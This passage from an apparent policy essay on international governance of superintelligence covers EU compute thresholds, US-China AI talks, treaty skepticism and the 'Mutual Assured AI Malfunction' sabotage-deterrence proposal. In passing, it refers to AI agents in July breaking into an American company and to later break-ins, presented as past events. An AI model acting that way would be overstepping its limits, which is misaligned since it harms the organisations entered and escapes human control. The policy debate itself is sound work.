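The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware, which it can do without a new statute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what the model can do. This second power is the better safeguard, but it depends on measuring capability, which is difficult and which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. The Commission says only that the threshold is under review.

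Erosion matters less for the first superintelligence than for its successors. A company trying to build the world's most capable system will probably use as many chips as it can get, so even an old threshold would cover it. The danger comes a few years later, when groups with far fewer chips can copy the result. A regime that stopped the leaders would have to keep finding smaller and smaller projects.

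### Enforcement between states

A national regulator can't inspect a data centre in another country, and the existing contacts between governments don't change that. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Such a channel could help a government explain that a break-in was an accident and not an attack, which would have been useful if the agents in July had entered a Chinese ministry instead of an American company. But neither country has agreed to any limits or to admit inspectors.

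Other governments want more, but they have proposed only talks or institutions, and none of the proposals gives anyone the power to stop a training run. Britain has called for an international compact. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact, hoping Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make one more likely. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asks the EU to support.

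McBride and Thierer (2025) think governments cannot attain the power to detect and stop a breach. They argue that nuclear treaties work because the goal is clear and the materials are scarce, whereas nobody agrees on what "aligned" AI means. Monitoring AI would require deep access to models, data and code, which rivals are unlikely to grant. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* also argues that states cheat when their security is at stake, so a treaty would restrain the United States and leave authoritarian governments free.

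Their point about alignment is a strong argument against a treaty that requires AI to have good values, but a much weaker one against a treaty that limits chips or the size of training runs, because those limits can be checked with little access to the models. They are right that training keeps getting cheaper, as the table of thresholds shows. Their alternative is for America to stay ahead, but that wouldn't prevent a loss of control in America, and the break-ins that came later were at American companies.

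Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states enforce a limit without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack because each would be destroyed in return. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, with a covert cyberattack if possible and a strike on its data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta, whose own data centres could become targets under this proposal, and he announced in November that superintelligence is arriving.

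The proposal has a more serious approach to enforcement than most diplomatic statements. It needs no international court, and it takes effect before a superintelligence exists. It also gives a government that doesn't believe losing control is a danger a reason to hold back, which a ban has difficulty doing.

However, the nuclear comparison is weak in several places, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation criticise it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but no agreed sign distinguishes a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas sabotaging an AI project would itself be the first attack. It would be more like a raid on another country's reactor, and the victim might go to war in response.

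The threat also has to be very reliable. Suppose a state spends C on a project that would be worth W if it succeeded, and its rivals stop the project with probability p. If sabotage costs the state nothing beyond what it has already spent, the attempt is worthwhile unless

p > 1 − C / W.

In an invented example where a superintelligence project costs $500 billion and dominance would be worth $10 trillion, rivals would need a 95% chance of stopping the project to deter it. The threat of wider retaliation would lower that figure. A smaller prize would also lower it, but dominance is supposed to be the largest prize in history. A project that grew quickly in a few hidden or well-defended buildings could easily have more than a 5% chance of surviving.

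Hendrycks and colleagues know that the arrangement could be unstable. They recommend that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside the data centres. Transparency would help the most, because a state that could see its rival's work would be less likely to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. But it would require governments to accept inspections, which are the hardest part of a treaty and which McBride and Thierer expect them to refuse.
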